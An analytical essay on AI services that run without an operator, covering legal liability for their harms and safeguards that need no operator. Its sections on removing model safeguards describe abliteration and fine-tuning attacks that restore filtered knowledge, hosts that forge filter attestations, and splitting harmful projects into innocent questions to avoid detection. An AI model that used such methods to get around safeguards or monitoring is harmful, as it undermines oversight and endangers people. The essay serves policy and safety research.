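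Qu and colleagues argue that central control can make independent agents rare but can't prevent them, and that a few could still do serious damage, as early malware did. This seems right. The first agents to meet all four conditions will probably use small models, which are cheap to run and easy to move, and so will be less capable than the best company-run agents of their time. How long that lasts depends on how quickly small models improve.

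### Are many systems safer than one?

Clifton and colleagues, who work on decentralized AI, argue that AI would be safer if many groups with different values developed it instead of a few companies. Long makes a related case for models that many people own. He thinks shared ownership would reduce the power of companies and large states, and that publishing the training data and methods would let users see what went into a model. Under his proposal, nobody could extract the weights, so removing the safeguards would require the other owners' agreement.

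Whether having more AI systems reduces risk depends on the type of failure. Suppose each of 50 independent systems has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. The chance that all 50 fail in the same year is practically zero, which should reassure people who worry about censorship or a service closing. But the chance that at least one fails is about 39%. If a single failure could cause a catastrophe, 50 systems are much more dangerous than one, unless the other 49 can contain the damage.

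The systems must also be independent of one another. All the Spore.fun agents used the same language model, so a flaw in it would have affected them all. Long's proposal doesn't provide the variety this argument needs either, because it gives one model many owners, and he expects them to pool their resources to build the largest models.

Long overstates the benefit of openness when he says it would eliminate the risk of hidden dangerous behavior. Allen and colleagues point out that even complete knowledge of the training data doesn't reveal how a model will behave, and that there is no generally effective method for finding backdoors in its weights. Openness can also spread dangerous knowledge. Clifton and colleagues give the example of an organization that discovers a risky technique and must describe it to all its members, any of whom could leak it, before they can vote on whether to use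 it.

Clifton and colleagues also concede that an AI organization with no humans in it could sell content, buy more computing power and be difficult to shut down. They reply that this may not matter, because people might be unable to shut down an AI as capable as a human even on a company's servers. Even if that is true of some future system, it doesn't justify giving up the ability to stop weaker ones, which can also do harm. The benefits that Clifton and colleagues want from diversity don't require giving it up either, since fifty organizations could develop different models and each keep the power to switch off its own.

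## Who answers for harm

Even if nobody can switch a service off, a court may be able to make somebody pay for the harm it does. People can be responsible for harm in four senses: they helped cause it, they could have prevented it, the law holds them liable for it, or a court can reach them. An ordinary company is usually responsible in all four senses, but when a service has no operator, each sense often applies to different people or to nobody.

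### One harmful answer

Suppose a man in France asks a chatbot on a company's website whether he can take two medicines together. The company passes his question to an open network, where an unknown host runs a downloaded open-weight model. A smart contract pays the host. The answer is wrong, and the man ends up in hospital.

| | Helped cause the harm | Could have prevented it | May be liable | Within a court's reach |
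|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's developer | Trained the model | Only before publishing the weights | Perhaps, if careless | Usually |
| Host | Ran the model | By refusing, though another host might have answered | Perhaps | Not while unknown |
| Website's company | Offered the chatbot | By filtering questions or answers | Most likely | Yes |
| Payment contract's authors | Made it easy to pay strangers | Not if nobody can change the contract | Unlikely for the code alone | If they used real names |
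| Token holders, if the network has votes | Very little | Only by voting together | Perhaps, as partners | The large ones |

Causation is the easiest part of liability to establish, since the man would not have received that answer without the developer, the host and the company. Courts therefore also ask who owed him a duty of care and who could have foreseen the injury. The host can't escape liability just because another machine would have given the same answer, but the company may know only the address of the host's cryptocurrency wallet. A cryptographic proof could show which weights produced the answer without revealing who ran them.

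If the same wrong answer had instead come from a chatbot that one company ran on its own machines, the man would still have to prove his case. But he would know whom to sue, where to send the papers and who would have to change the product if he won.

### Code that nobody owns

No court seems to have ruled yet on an AI service without an operator. The closest precedents all come from finance and concern software that moves or trades money.

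Tornado Cash is a set of programs, called smart contracts, on the Ethereum blockchain that hide where cryptocurrency came from. A user pays a fixed amount into a shared pool, receives a password and later withdraws the same amount to a different address. The more people use the pool, the harder it is to match deposits with withdrawals. The developers could change the pool contracts at first, but in 2020 they gave up that power in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, leaving at least 20 contracts that nobody can alter or remove.

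The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, which barred Americans from using it. The Treasury alleged that people had laundered over $7 billion through the service, including more than $455 million stolen by a North Korean hacking group, according to Levin, McDonald and colleagues in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*. Six users sued, including one who had wanted to donate to Ukraine without Russian hackers tracing the gift to him.

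The users won on appeal in November 2024. The sanctions law lets the president block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. In *Van Loon v. TREA*, Willett (2024) wrote for the appeals court that property must be something a person can own, and that nobody can own a program that nobody can change, remove or keep others from using. The sanctions had not stopped the North Koreans from withdrawing their money. He also rejected the Treasury's argument that the programs were contracts or services, because a contract needs another party who can agree to it and a service needs human effort.

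The decision interprets one statute and covers only contracts that nobody can change. Levin and colleagues point out that the court left open whether the Treasury could sanction contracts that somebody still controls, and whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" it could sanction. Parts of the service could still be changed, including a registry of "relayers", who paid users' transaction fees and charged them for doing so. The Heritage Foundation's *Ending the Treasury Department's Regulatory Overreach on Crypto Mixer Tornado Cash* reports that the judges recognized the "real-world downsides of certain uncontrollable technology" but said that only Congress could fill the gap in the law. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in 2025.

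In the medicine example, this reasoning would protect at most the payment contract. Ethereum's computers will run that contract for anyone who pays the fee, but the language model runs on a graphics card whose owner can unplug it, choose which models to load and spend the earnings. The card, the earnings and the website are ordinary property. The payment may also help an investigator find the host because, as Willett explains, anyone who connects a wallet address to a person can see that address's other transactions.

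### The developer in court

Tornado Cash's protection did not extend to the people who wrote it. US prosecutors charged one of them, Roman Storm, with conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, to launder money and to evade sanctions. In 2025 a jury convicted him on the licensing charge but could not agree on the other two.

Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* describes an April 2026 hearing on Storm's request for an acquittal. His lawyers argued that maintaining a lawful tool for ordinary users did not make him an accomplice of the criminals who also used it. Prosecutors replied that his work had helped money launderers and that he had profited from it. One prosecutor implied that even people whose money had mixed with criminals' money might be liable. Judge Katherine Polk Failla did not rule that day, and prosecutors had asked for a retrial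 in October on the two undecided charges, so the case had settled little about what a developer owes to strangers.

Even a final conviction would apply only loosely to AI. The licensing charge depends on a law about businesses that move money, which a developer does not do by publishing model weights. The argument about maintenance is more relevant. Storm's defense is that he wrote open-source code and did not control how others used it, according to Asianet Newsable's *The Tornado Cash Trial Is Not Over Yet*. If courts distinguish publishing from maintaining, a developer who releases a model and stops working on it will be legally safer than one who keeps repairing the service, although the latter can do more about misuse.

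Calling a system trustless may also weaken its users' complaints. Protos' *Code is Law* reports that in 2026 Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted two brothers who had taken about $25 million from automated traders on Ethereum. She called Ethereum a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use" and found that prosecutors had not proved any material false statement. A host that passes off a small model as a large one makes a false statement, so it could still face a fraud charge. Fraud would be much harder to prove if the network's users had never been promised a particular model.

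### Suing the people who vote

Holders of a network's tokens sometimes govern it by voting. Such a group is called a *decentralized autonomous organization*, or DAO, and it may have no company behind it. Its members have often assumed that nobody could sue them as a group.

In 2022, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a US financial regulator, sued Ooki DAO for operating an unregistered trading platform without the required customer checks. The court let the CFTC deliver the legal papers by posting them on the DAO's discussion forum. Matsumura and Hopkins explain in *The Legal Landscape for DAOs* that token holders could vote to update the code, suspend trading and direct users' funds. The court concluded that people ran the service and that it could treat them as an *unincorporated association*, a group that can be sued even though it isn't a company.

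Nobody appeared to defend Ooki, so the CFTC won by default in June 2023. The judge imposed a penalty of $643,542 and permanent trading bans. He also ordered the DAO, and any company providing its web hosting or domain name, to take the website down (CFTC, 2023). A web-hosting company can comply with such an order even if none of the token holders does, but it can't remove a smart contract from a blockchain.

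Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* notes that the judgment has little force as precedent because nobody argued the other side. People are unlikely to volunteer to defend a DAO in future cases either, since, as Matsumura and Hopkins point out, anyone who speaks for a DAO risks becoming personally liable for it.

Andrew Samuels's lawsuit against Lido, a DAO that pools customers' cryptocurrency and stakes it on Ethereum for a fee, led to a contested ruling. Samuels bought about 132 of Lido's tokens on an exchange in 2023 and sold them at a loss. He sued because Lido had never registered the tokens as securities. Lido did not answer, even after his lawyers posted a notice on its forum that they were seeking an entry of default. A company called Dolphin then appeared in the case and argued that Lido was only software, so there was nobody to sue.

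Chhabria (2024) rejected that defense in *Samuels v. Lido DAO*. According to the complaint, Lido had a treasury, made decisions by vote and had hired more than 70 people. Samuels was also suing the people who operated one version of the code, not the code itself, which anyone could copy.

Under California law, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership, even if they did not intend to. Unless they have agreed otherwise, each partner is liable for all of the partnership's debts. If Samuels and other buyers won $10 million, they could collect the whole amount from one rich partner, who would then have to pursue the others for their shares. Chhabria let the case proceed against three investment firms that had taken part in Lido's governance or announced that they would. He dismissed a fourth, Robot Ventures, because the complaint alleged little more than that the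 firm had bought tokens.

The judge was deciding only whether the lawsuit could continue, so he had to assume that the allegations were true. He did not decide whether the partners were just the founders, the large holders or everyone with a token. An earlier case concerned bZx DAO, Ooki's predecessor, whose users lost $1.7 million after a phishing attack on a developer. In that case, another California court found it plausible that every token holder was a partner, since each allegedly had a right to share in the profits.

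An AI network with a token, a treasury and paying customers could fit this reasoning well. The contributors in Long's proposed system would own shares of a model, so they look like co-owners of a business, and each might be liable for a model that none of them could stop. MeshLLM is a poorer fit because a partnership requires a business run for profit, and MeshLLM has no token and no payments. An unincorporated association doesn't need to seek profit, but a court would still have to find that the hosts had joined for a common purpose and were not just strangers running the same program.

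Chhabria's approach could also discourage people from making a network safer. He dismissed the claims against Robot Ventures because the complaint did not show that it took part. Campaigning to block a dangerous model makes a token holder look more like a partner, and less like a passive investor, than ignoring every vote does.

### Looking for control

The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, decides who is responsible by looking at control rather than ownership or partnership. Its 2021 guidance on virtual assets does not treat a program as a regulated business. But creators, owners and operators may fall under the rules if they keep "control or sufficient influence" over a financial service, even one that appears decentralized. Signs of this include profiting from the service, being able to set its terms and having a continuing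 relationship with its users.

In the medicine example, the company clearly controls its website. The host controls one machine, and the model's developer controls nothing after publication. The test works well against a network that is called decentralized even though a few people hold the keys, as in Bittensor. It is less clear for a large token holder who can influence a network but can't refuse any prompts. A regulator has to decide how much influence is "sufficient", often after the harm has happened.

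US legislators have considered a narrower test. The CLARITY Act, a bill on cryptocurrency markets that the House of Representatives passed in July 2025, would prevent developers from being treated as money transmitters if they cannot move customers' money on their own. The bill was still before Congress when prosecutors sought Storm's retrial in early 2026. Asianet Newsable reports that Charles Hoskinson, the founder of the Cardano blockchain, gave the question of developers' responsibility as his main reason for opposing the bill.

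Holding money is a convenient test because the ledger usually shows who can move it. An AI service has no exact equivalent, but the closest is probably the power to read, refuse or change a request. By that standard, an ordinary host has some control over the answers it gives. A host whose protected hardware hides the prompts from it has much less, though it can still choose not to run the machine. The company that runs the website has control whenever a question passes through its servers unencrypted.

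### The example under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, assigns duties by role. A *provider* develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges. Someone who puts an AI system into service under their own name is also a provider. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The Act can apply to providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU.

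The developer in the example is the provider of a general-purpose model. The company behind the website is probably the provider of an AI system, because it built a chatbot around the model and offers it under its own name. The company must make sure users know they are talking to a machine. The man is not a deployer, since he was asking about his own medicines. The smart contract is not a provider or a deployer, because only a person or an organization can have these roles.

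The host is the hardest to classify because it runs the model but does not offer a product under its own name or decide what the chatbot is for. It could argue that it only rents out computing power, as a cloud company does. A regulator might answer that a host that chooses the model and takes requests from the public is using an AI system under its own authority. The definitions do not clearly settle the point, and a regulator would still have to find the host.

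The Act's exemptions for open-source software help the developer more than the company. A developer that publishes a model's weights, architecture and instructions for use under a free license doesn't have to supply the technical documentation that other providers must give regulators and companies building on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It loses the exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A separate exemption for open-source AI systems doesn't cover high-risk uses, prohibited practices or the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI. A company that charges for access can't rely on the model's free license to exempt its own service.

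If the man had reached the network with his own software instead, there might be no company offering a system under its name. The developer would then be the only party with a clear role under the Act, and it could do nothing more about the copy of the model he used.

The Act also relies mainly on regulators and fines, and does not itself give an injured person a right to compensation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive provides that right for products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, so the man could claim against the manufacturer of a defective chatbot without proving carelessness. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. This might protect a volunteer who published the weights, but not a company that built them into a paid service.

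### Who should pay

One option is to hold nobody liable and leave the loss with the person who suffers it. Supporters can argue that a user who chooses a network with no operator accepts the risk, and that publishing software is a form of speech. Storm's lawyers make the speech argument against his prosecution. The argument about risk is reasonable when the user was warned and understood the warning, but it fails for people who never used the service, such as the victim of a fraud written with a model's help. Holding nobody liable would also reward companies for giving up control of a product just before it caused trouble.

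Developers are the easiest to find, and they have the best chance to test a model before release. But making them liable for every later use would be hard to justify, because they can't supervise the copies and other people may have removed the safeguards. A university that released a small model could face claims from around the world, while an anonymous developer could ignore them. Making developers liable only for carelessness before release avoids part of this problem. The injured person would have to show that the developer skipped tests or safeguards that a careful developer would have used, and that this led to the injury.

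Hosts earn money from the answers and can choose which models to run. But a BeeNet host that answers 2,000 requests a day, each with 500 tokens, earns about $20 a year, so a $100,000 injury claim would equal about 5,000 years of its earnings. Strict liability would probably drive away honest hosts who had given their names and leave the work to hosts nobody could find. Liability for knowingly running a model made for crime would be easier to defend, because hosts would not have to read every prompt.

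Token holders profit if the network grows, and the largest are often investment firms with money and a known address. Under full partnership liability, though, somebody with $50 of tokens could owe millions. Making each holder pay only in proportion to their tokens would be fairer to small investors, but victims could recover less. If the owners of 60% of the tokens were unknown, a person with a $100,000 claim could collect at most $40,000. Matsumura and Hopkins suggest that a DAO use a "legal wrapper", a company or similar body that can sign contracts and appear in court on its behalf. This gives victims somebody to sue, but the wrapper may limit its members' liability and own almost nothing.

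Insurance could pay victims even when nobody can identify the host. Matsumura and Hopkins's law firm, Fenwick, has developed a policy for DAOs, mainly to protect investors and people who take part in governance from claims. A compensation pool for victims would instead collect a charge on each answer. If one answer in ten million caused a $100,000 injury, the charge would have to be one cent, about 250 times what a BeeNet customer pays for a 500-token answer. If the rate were one in ten billion, the charge would add 25% to the price. Nobody knows the real rate, and it would differ greatly between medical questions and product labels.

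A pool also needs somebody to collect the money and decide which claims are genuine. A permissionless network can't force hosts to contribute, and those who didn't want to pay could switch to a copy of the software without the charge. A government could run the pool instead. The Product Liability Directive allows EU countries to set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for victims who can't find anyone liable to pay. Such a scheme would spread the cost of accidents but give a careless host little reason to improve.

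The companies that run websites and apps are the most practical place to begin. In the medicine example, the company chose the network, presented the answer to the man and could have screened questions about medicines. It can buy insurance, refuse to use hosts who won't identify themselves and demand deposits from them. It may also be able to recover some of the damages from a host or developer that was at fault, in which case a business, rather than a patient, would have to trace them.

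The objection is that this makes companies gatekeepers again. They will refuse borderline requests to avoid lawsuits, and the people they turn away can connect to the network directly. Liability should therefore depend on what a company does. One that only publishes free software for reaching the network has less control than one that selects models, takes payment and delivers the answers. Most ordinary users would then have somebody to sue, since most are likely to arrive through a website or an app. People who connect directly, and anyone they harm, would still have to find the host or rely on a public compensation scheme.

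## Safeguards that do not need an operator

Compensation helps only after somebody has been hurt. Preventing harm on a network without an operator requires either safeguards that work without anyone refusing requests or help from whoever still controls something the network depends on. The table lists the main options.

| Safeguard | Who applies it | What it stops | Who can undo it | Cost to legitimate users |
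|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous usage credits | A server and a smart contract | Unpaid or excessive use | Anyone who can afford more deposits | Money tied up in a deposit |
| Attested filter | Each host | Requests the filter recognizes | A host that removes it, or a user who picks another host | Wrongly blocked requests |
| Filtered training data | The developer, before release | Answers that need the missing knowledge | Anyone who retrains the model or supplies the knowledge | Less help in the same field |
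| Chip controls | Governments and suppliers | Large services for excluded customers | People who already own enough chips | Licenses and identity checks |
| Emergency stop | A committee with keys | Whatever the keys control | Hosts that change their software | Everybody loses access |
| Required proofs | A regulator | Unapproved models at companies that comply | Hosts the regulator can't reach | Higher prices |

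### Limited use without an account

A company normally limits use through accounts, which also let it connect every prompt to a customer. *ZK API Usage Credits*, by Crapis and Buterin, describes a way to limit use without knowing who the user is. BitDegree's *New Ethereum Proposal Targets Private, Spam-Free AI Use* dates the proposal to February 10 and identifies Crapis as the Ethereum Foundation's AI lead.

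1. The user's software picks a secret number, k, and sends its hash to a smart contract together with a deposit, D. The contract adds the hash to a public list of depositors.
2. Each request uses up one numbered ticket, starting with ticket 0. For ticket i, the software hashes k and i together to get another secret number, a. The hash of a is the ticket's serial number.
3. The software hashes the message to get a number x, then calculates y = k + a × x. It sends the server the message, the serial number, x, y and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the sender is on the list, has calculated y correctly and has enough credit, but not which depositor the sender is.
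4. The server checks the proof, confirms that nobody has used the serial number before, and runs the model.
5. If the request costs less than the maximum price, C, the server returns a signed refund for the difference. Later proofs count all refunds so far, R, and the user can use ticket i only if (i + 1) × C ≤ D + R.

A user who deposits $100 can make 500 requests at a maximum price of 20 cents each. If each request actually costs 5 cents, refunds let the user make nearly 2,000 requests.

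Every ticket has a different a, so the server can't tell from the numbers that two requests came from the same person. One pair of x and y doesn't reveal k either, because many straight lines pass through a single point. But a user who uses the same ticket for two messages gives the server two points on one line. Suppose k is 7 and a is 3, and the messages hash to 2 and 5. The values of y are 13 and 22, so the slope is (22 − 13)/(5 − 2) = 3, and k must be 13 − 3 × 2 = 7. Anyone who works out k can take the deposit.

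This prevents cheating on payment without any judgment about the user. A wealthy person can still use the service as much as they like by making more deposits. One person who replied to the proposal pointed out that providers usually welcome unlimited requests if the customer pays for each one. Rate limits matter more for free services, where a spammer would need to lock up money for thousands of identities.

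The anonymity is also incomplete. Another reply to *ZK API Usage Credits* noted that the deposit is a public transaction, and an exchange's identity records may link it to a name. A former Hugging Face engineer added that the server can group requests by their length and timing. Because of a flaw in vLLM, since fixed, observers could use response times to tell, almost perfectly, whether two requests began with the same text. The engineer suggested selling requests and answers in a few fixed sizes, so that many look alike, and estimated that this would add 20 to 40% to the cost. Even then, what people write might identify them.

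### Abuse still needs a judge

Anyone can verify mathematically that a user has spent a ticket twice, but not that a request is abusive. Crapis and Buterin therefore add a second deposit, S, which the server can destroy if a request breaks the server's rules. The server can't keep the money, so it has no financial reason to make false accusations. The ledger records each penalty, so outsiders can see how often the server imposes them.

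Whoever runs the server still decides whom to penalize, and could do so carelessly or because a government told them to. Users might have to give up their anonymity to appeal. The proposal's steps also omit how the contract would find the right deposit to destroy, since the ticket's serial number is meant to hide which deposit it belongs to.

The second deposit is a weak deterrent unless it is large. Suppose an abusive answer is worth $50 to the user, and the server recognizes and refuses one such request in ten. Abusers lose money on average only if S is more than $450. Honest users would have to lock up the same amount, which would exclude many people who can't afford their own hardware.

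Separating requests from each other protects users, but it also makes some misuse harder to detect. In an example from the replies, a provider can't tell that the person asking how to overthrow the Iranian government also likes a particular restaurant, which could save a dissident's life. The same separation hides a person who divides a harmful project into twenty innocent-looking questions, a pattern that a company with user accounts might notice.

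A network could replace the server with a randomly drawn jury, as some networks do to settle disputes about computation. But those juries compare numbers that honest members should agree on. Jurors screening requests for abuse have to read them, and may honestly disagree about what they mean.

### Filters that a user can check

If a host runs a filter inside a TEE, the attestation can show that the host loaded it along with the main model. A cryptographic proof could cover the filter in a similar way, but would take more computation. The filter can then block a request without anyone reading it, so users can have both screening and some privacy.

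This is useful to people who want a filter. A school could connect its pupils only to hosts that run a particular filter, and a company that is responsible for harm done through its app could do the same. But a fraudster would choose a host without a filter, or one that had forged its attestation. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone with access to an open-weight model can trivially disable safeguards outside the model.

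A network could admit only hosts that run an approved filter. Somebody would then have to choose the filter, set its strictness and approve new versions. That party could block a subject across the whole network, which is much of an operator's power. In a less centralized arrangement, several organizations would publish lists of filters they recommend, and each app would pick one.

### Leaving knowledge out of the model

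A safeguard inside a model's weights is copied along with the model and needs nobody to enforce it. Trained refusals are one such safeguard, but users can remove them by abliteration or by *fine-tuning* (training a finished model further on a smaller set of data). *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine attacks, with 40 trials for each combination of model and attack. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general ability. Every model scored above 0.74 on a 0-to-1 scale for harmful answers after at least one attack, including five versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had specially hardened.

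Removing dangerous material from the training data works better, because an attacker then has to teach the model something new. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights to know little about topics related to biological weapons. They listed suspicious terms and flagged documents that contained at least two. Their stronger filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. A milder version used a small model to identify and keep harmless flagged documents in the final phase. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

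They then tried to restore the filtered-out knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biology text. The filtered models withstood this for more than ten times as long as models with the best defenses added after training. Yet the attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics cards, so a determined group could afford a much longer one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* similarly notes that even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

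On an open network, only one person has to pay to restore the knowledge. If that cost $10,000 and a thousand people used the altered copy, the cost would average $10 per user. Tamper resistance therefore protects best against people who act alone, and less well once somebody has shared a successful attack.

Attackers can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a scientific abstract that contained the answer, the models did well on questions they otherwise couldn't answer. Adding a defense that disrupts how the models process harmful text helped, but no defense they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. They note that anyone who can find the right text can also read it, so the model may add little.

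Two 2026 studies suggest that developers can make dangerous knowledge harder to restore. Both used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models, which is encouraging because the dangerous models will be large.

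But that factor measures how much the model failed to learn during its original training, and an attacker who fine-tunes it doesn't have to repeat all that training. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured more directly how much data an attacker needs. Glarou and Jaggi trained models on filtered data and, during training, also adjusted the weights to make the models worse at medical text. For a model with a billion weights, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text to match an unfiltered model as they would have needed if the data had only been filtered.

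Neither study shows how a model with hundreds of billions of weights would behave. Casper and colleagues also report that one version of filtering had no useful effect on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. They conclude that filtering works for whole fields of science or engineering but not for narrow topics or for habits such as toxicity, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion. Removing the knowledge needed to attack computers while keeping the knowledge needed to defend them would be especially hard.

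Leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data also makes the model less helpful to legitimate users who work on the same subjects. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the developers of Evo 2, a biology model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and that the developers of ESM3-open, another biology model, left out many viral proteins. A vaccine researcher might need that material. Other researchers have since fine-tuned Evo 2 on the excluded genomes and improved some of the abilities its developers were worried about.

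A developer can instead train a model so that the dangerous knowledge collects in a small group of weights, then delete those weights before publishing the model. The developer could keep the complete version for trusted customers. The vaccine researcher could then use it, but only through a company that checks who its customers are. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested this approach on models with at most 254 million weights, so the method is at an early stage.

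The developer also decides alone what counts as dangerous. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that the same filters can remove information about historical events or political opinions. Users of an open-weight model can try to restore what is missing, but techniques that stop terrorists from restoring dangerous knowledge would also stop these users.

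### Storage sites, chips and payments

Storage sites can delete only their own copies of a model, which achieves little once many people have downloaded it. Casper and colleagues reported in March 2026 that people were downloading gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

Chips are much harder to copy. A US rule on remote access to advanced chips took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued it, wants to stop companies from avoiding export restrictions by using chips in third countries. The main condition, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), is that a supplier needs a license if it knows that a data center will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. That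 is about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 cards, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch.

The limit applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones that share resources and balance work as one unit. A large network of independent hosts might fit part of that definition, but the rule would be hard to apply. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the duties fall on companies that supply the chips or hold them afterward. In a network of strangers, each host may have only a few cards and not know where its customers are.

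The rule could still keep such networks out of large data centers. Suppliers must ask about a data center's customers, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that they must resolve any failure to answer before they go ahead. The rule covers access through intermediaries, as well as chips already installed abroad if their use changes. A data center that rented its chips to an anonymous network couldn't identify the end users, so a cautious supplier might refuse to sell to it.

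The rule is poorly targeted as a safeguard against misuse, though, because it depends on where a customer's company is based rather than on what the customer does with the model. The memory of 750 H100 cards could hold the weights of about 40 copies of a model with 2.8 trillion weights, stored at 4 bits each, and a criminal group would need only one copy. A Chinese company with a lawful purpose, however, needs a license above the limit unless it uses the computing only for a commercial recommendation system. The rule also applies when somebody uses remote access to train or supply models for the restricted companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

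The same rule removed an export control on model weights that the government had never enforced. The rule's legal basis may be uncertain. WilmerHale notes that BIS had previously advised companies that export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, and that BIS had asked Congress for a new law.

The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposed building mechanisms into chips that could restrict computations of a certain size to users with a current license. The license issuer could then refuse licenses to hosts on any network that used those chips, even a network without an operator. Chips without the mechanism would be unaffected, and a license based on the size of a computation would not distinguish a hospital from a fraudster.

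Payment companies have some control even over a host that takes cryptocurrency, because the host usually needs an exchange to convert its earnings into money for electricity. Crapis and Buterin's examples use USDC, a dollar-backed token that its issuer can freeze at particular addresses. These companies know who paid but not what the customer asked, so they can only block a host's whole business, including lawful requests.

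### Emergency-stop committees

A network could give several people keys and let them stop the service in an emergency if enough of them agree. The number of signatures required strongly affects whether they can act. If a committee has nine members, and each independently has a 70% chance of being reachable when a crisis begins, the chance of reaching enough of them is about 90% if five signatures are required and about 46% if seven are.

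| Signatures needed | Chance that enough members are reachable | Members a government must coerce to force a stop | Members who can block a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 90% | 5 | 5 |
| 7 of 9 | 46% | 7 | 3 |

Requiring more signatures protects users from a wrongful shutdown, but makes the committee more likely to fail to act when people need it to. The committee can stop the service however many signatures are required. If a court can identify enough members to order them to act, the network has an operator again, whereas anonymous members have an operator's power and nobody can hold them responsible for how they use it.

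Designers could limit a committee's power to stop models in an emergency, for example by letting it suspend only one model for 72 hours and requiring it to publish a reason. This would reduce the harm from a mistake, but the committee would still have to judge whether there was an emergency. A suspension also works only if hosts stop serving the model. A committee that controls the payment contract can halt payments, but hosts that run their own version of the software can keep answering requests.

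### Can proofs show that a company serves only approved models?

Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could have regulatory uses, such as verifying compliance with rules on the pace of AI development, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026). Enter.co's *FlashProve* describes a more specific use, in which a regulator could require a company to prove that it serves only approved models without revealing its weights or hardware.

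Under this scheme, an independent evaluator could test a model, and the regulator could then add that model's commitment to a public list. The company would keep a record of its answers and register a hash of the record, so that it couldn't change any of them later. The regulator would then pick answers at random and ask the company to prove that they came from an approved model. If 1% of the recorded answers came from an unapproved model, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. The company would need to prove only the sampled answers, which avoids most of the enormous amount of computation needed to prove them all.

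Committing to the weights is a smaller burden. Help Net Security reports that FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to do this for Llama 4 Maverick, and that each commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. A company with a million requests a day would have to make a new one about every 16 days. But the software is not ready for this use. Ticong reports that Anthropic describes it as an unmaintained research artifact and has not announced plans to build it into its commercial services.

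It is harder to prove that the company used only approved models. Proofs can show that the recorded answers came from approved models, but not that the company recorded every answer. Customers could report missing answers, but those who wanted an unapproved model would have no reason to.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives inspectors two separate tasks. They must check the computing that a company or country declares, and look for computing it hasn't declared, including "large, decentralized collections of AI chips". For the second task, the paper suggests methods such as inspections, whistleblower programs and intelligence work. Its plan covers the use of thousands of chips over several months and deliberately excludes smaller activities. The paper also warns that verification could concentrate information and power, and suggests requiring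 several parties to approve any enforcement action.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) proposes a way to make the record harder to falsify. Inspectors would attach devices to a data center's network cables to record a hash of everything passing through. They could later pick random pieces of work and have a secure facility run them again, or use cryptographic proofs once those are practical. Cameras or guards would have to watch the site constantly. Rival governments might accept this at a few hundred data centers, but nobody could monitor the homes of thousands of volunteers this way.

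Cankaya considers the secret use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to detect. A proof that the approved model ran would not reveal this, so inspectors would also have to examine the prompts and answers.

A regulator can impose these checks on a company with an office, a bank account and customers it wants to keep. An anonymous host can ignore the regulator, and its users won't insist on a proof if they came for a model the regulator rejected. A network could refuse to pay hosts that don't provide a valid proof, but somebody would have to maintain its list of approved models, and hosts could still serve other models outside the network's payment system.
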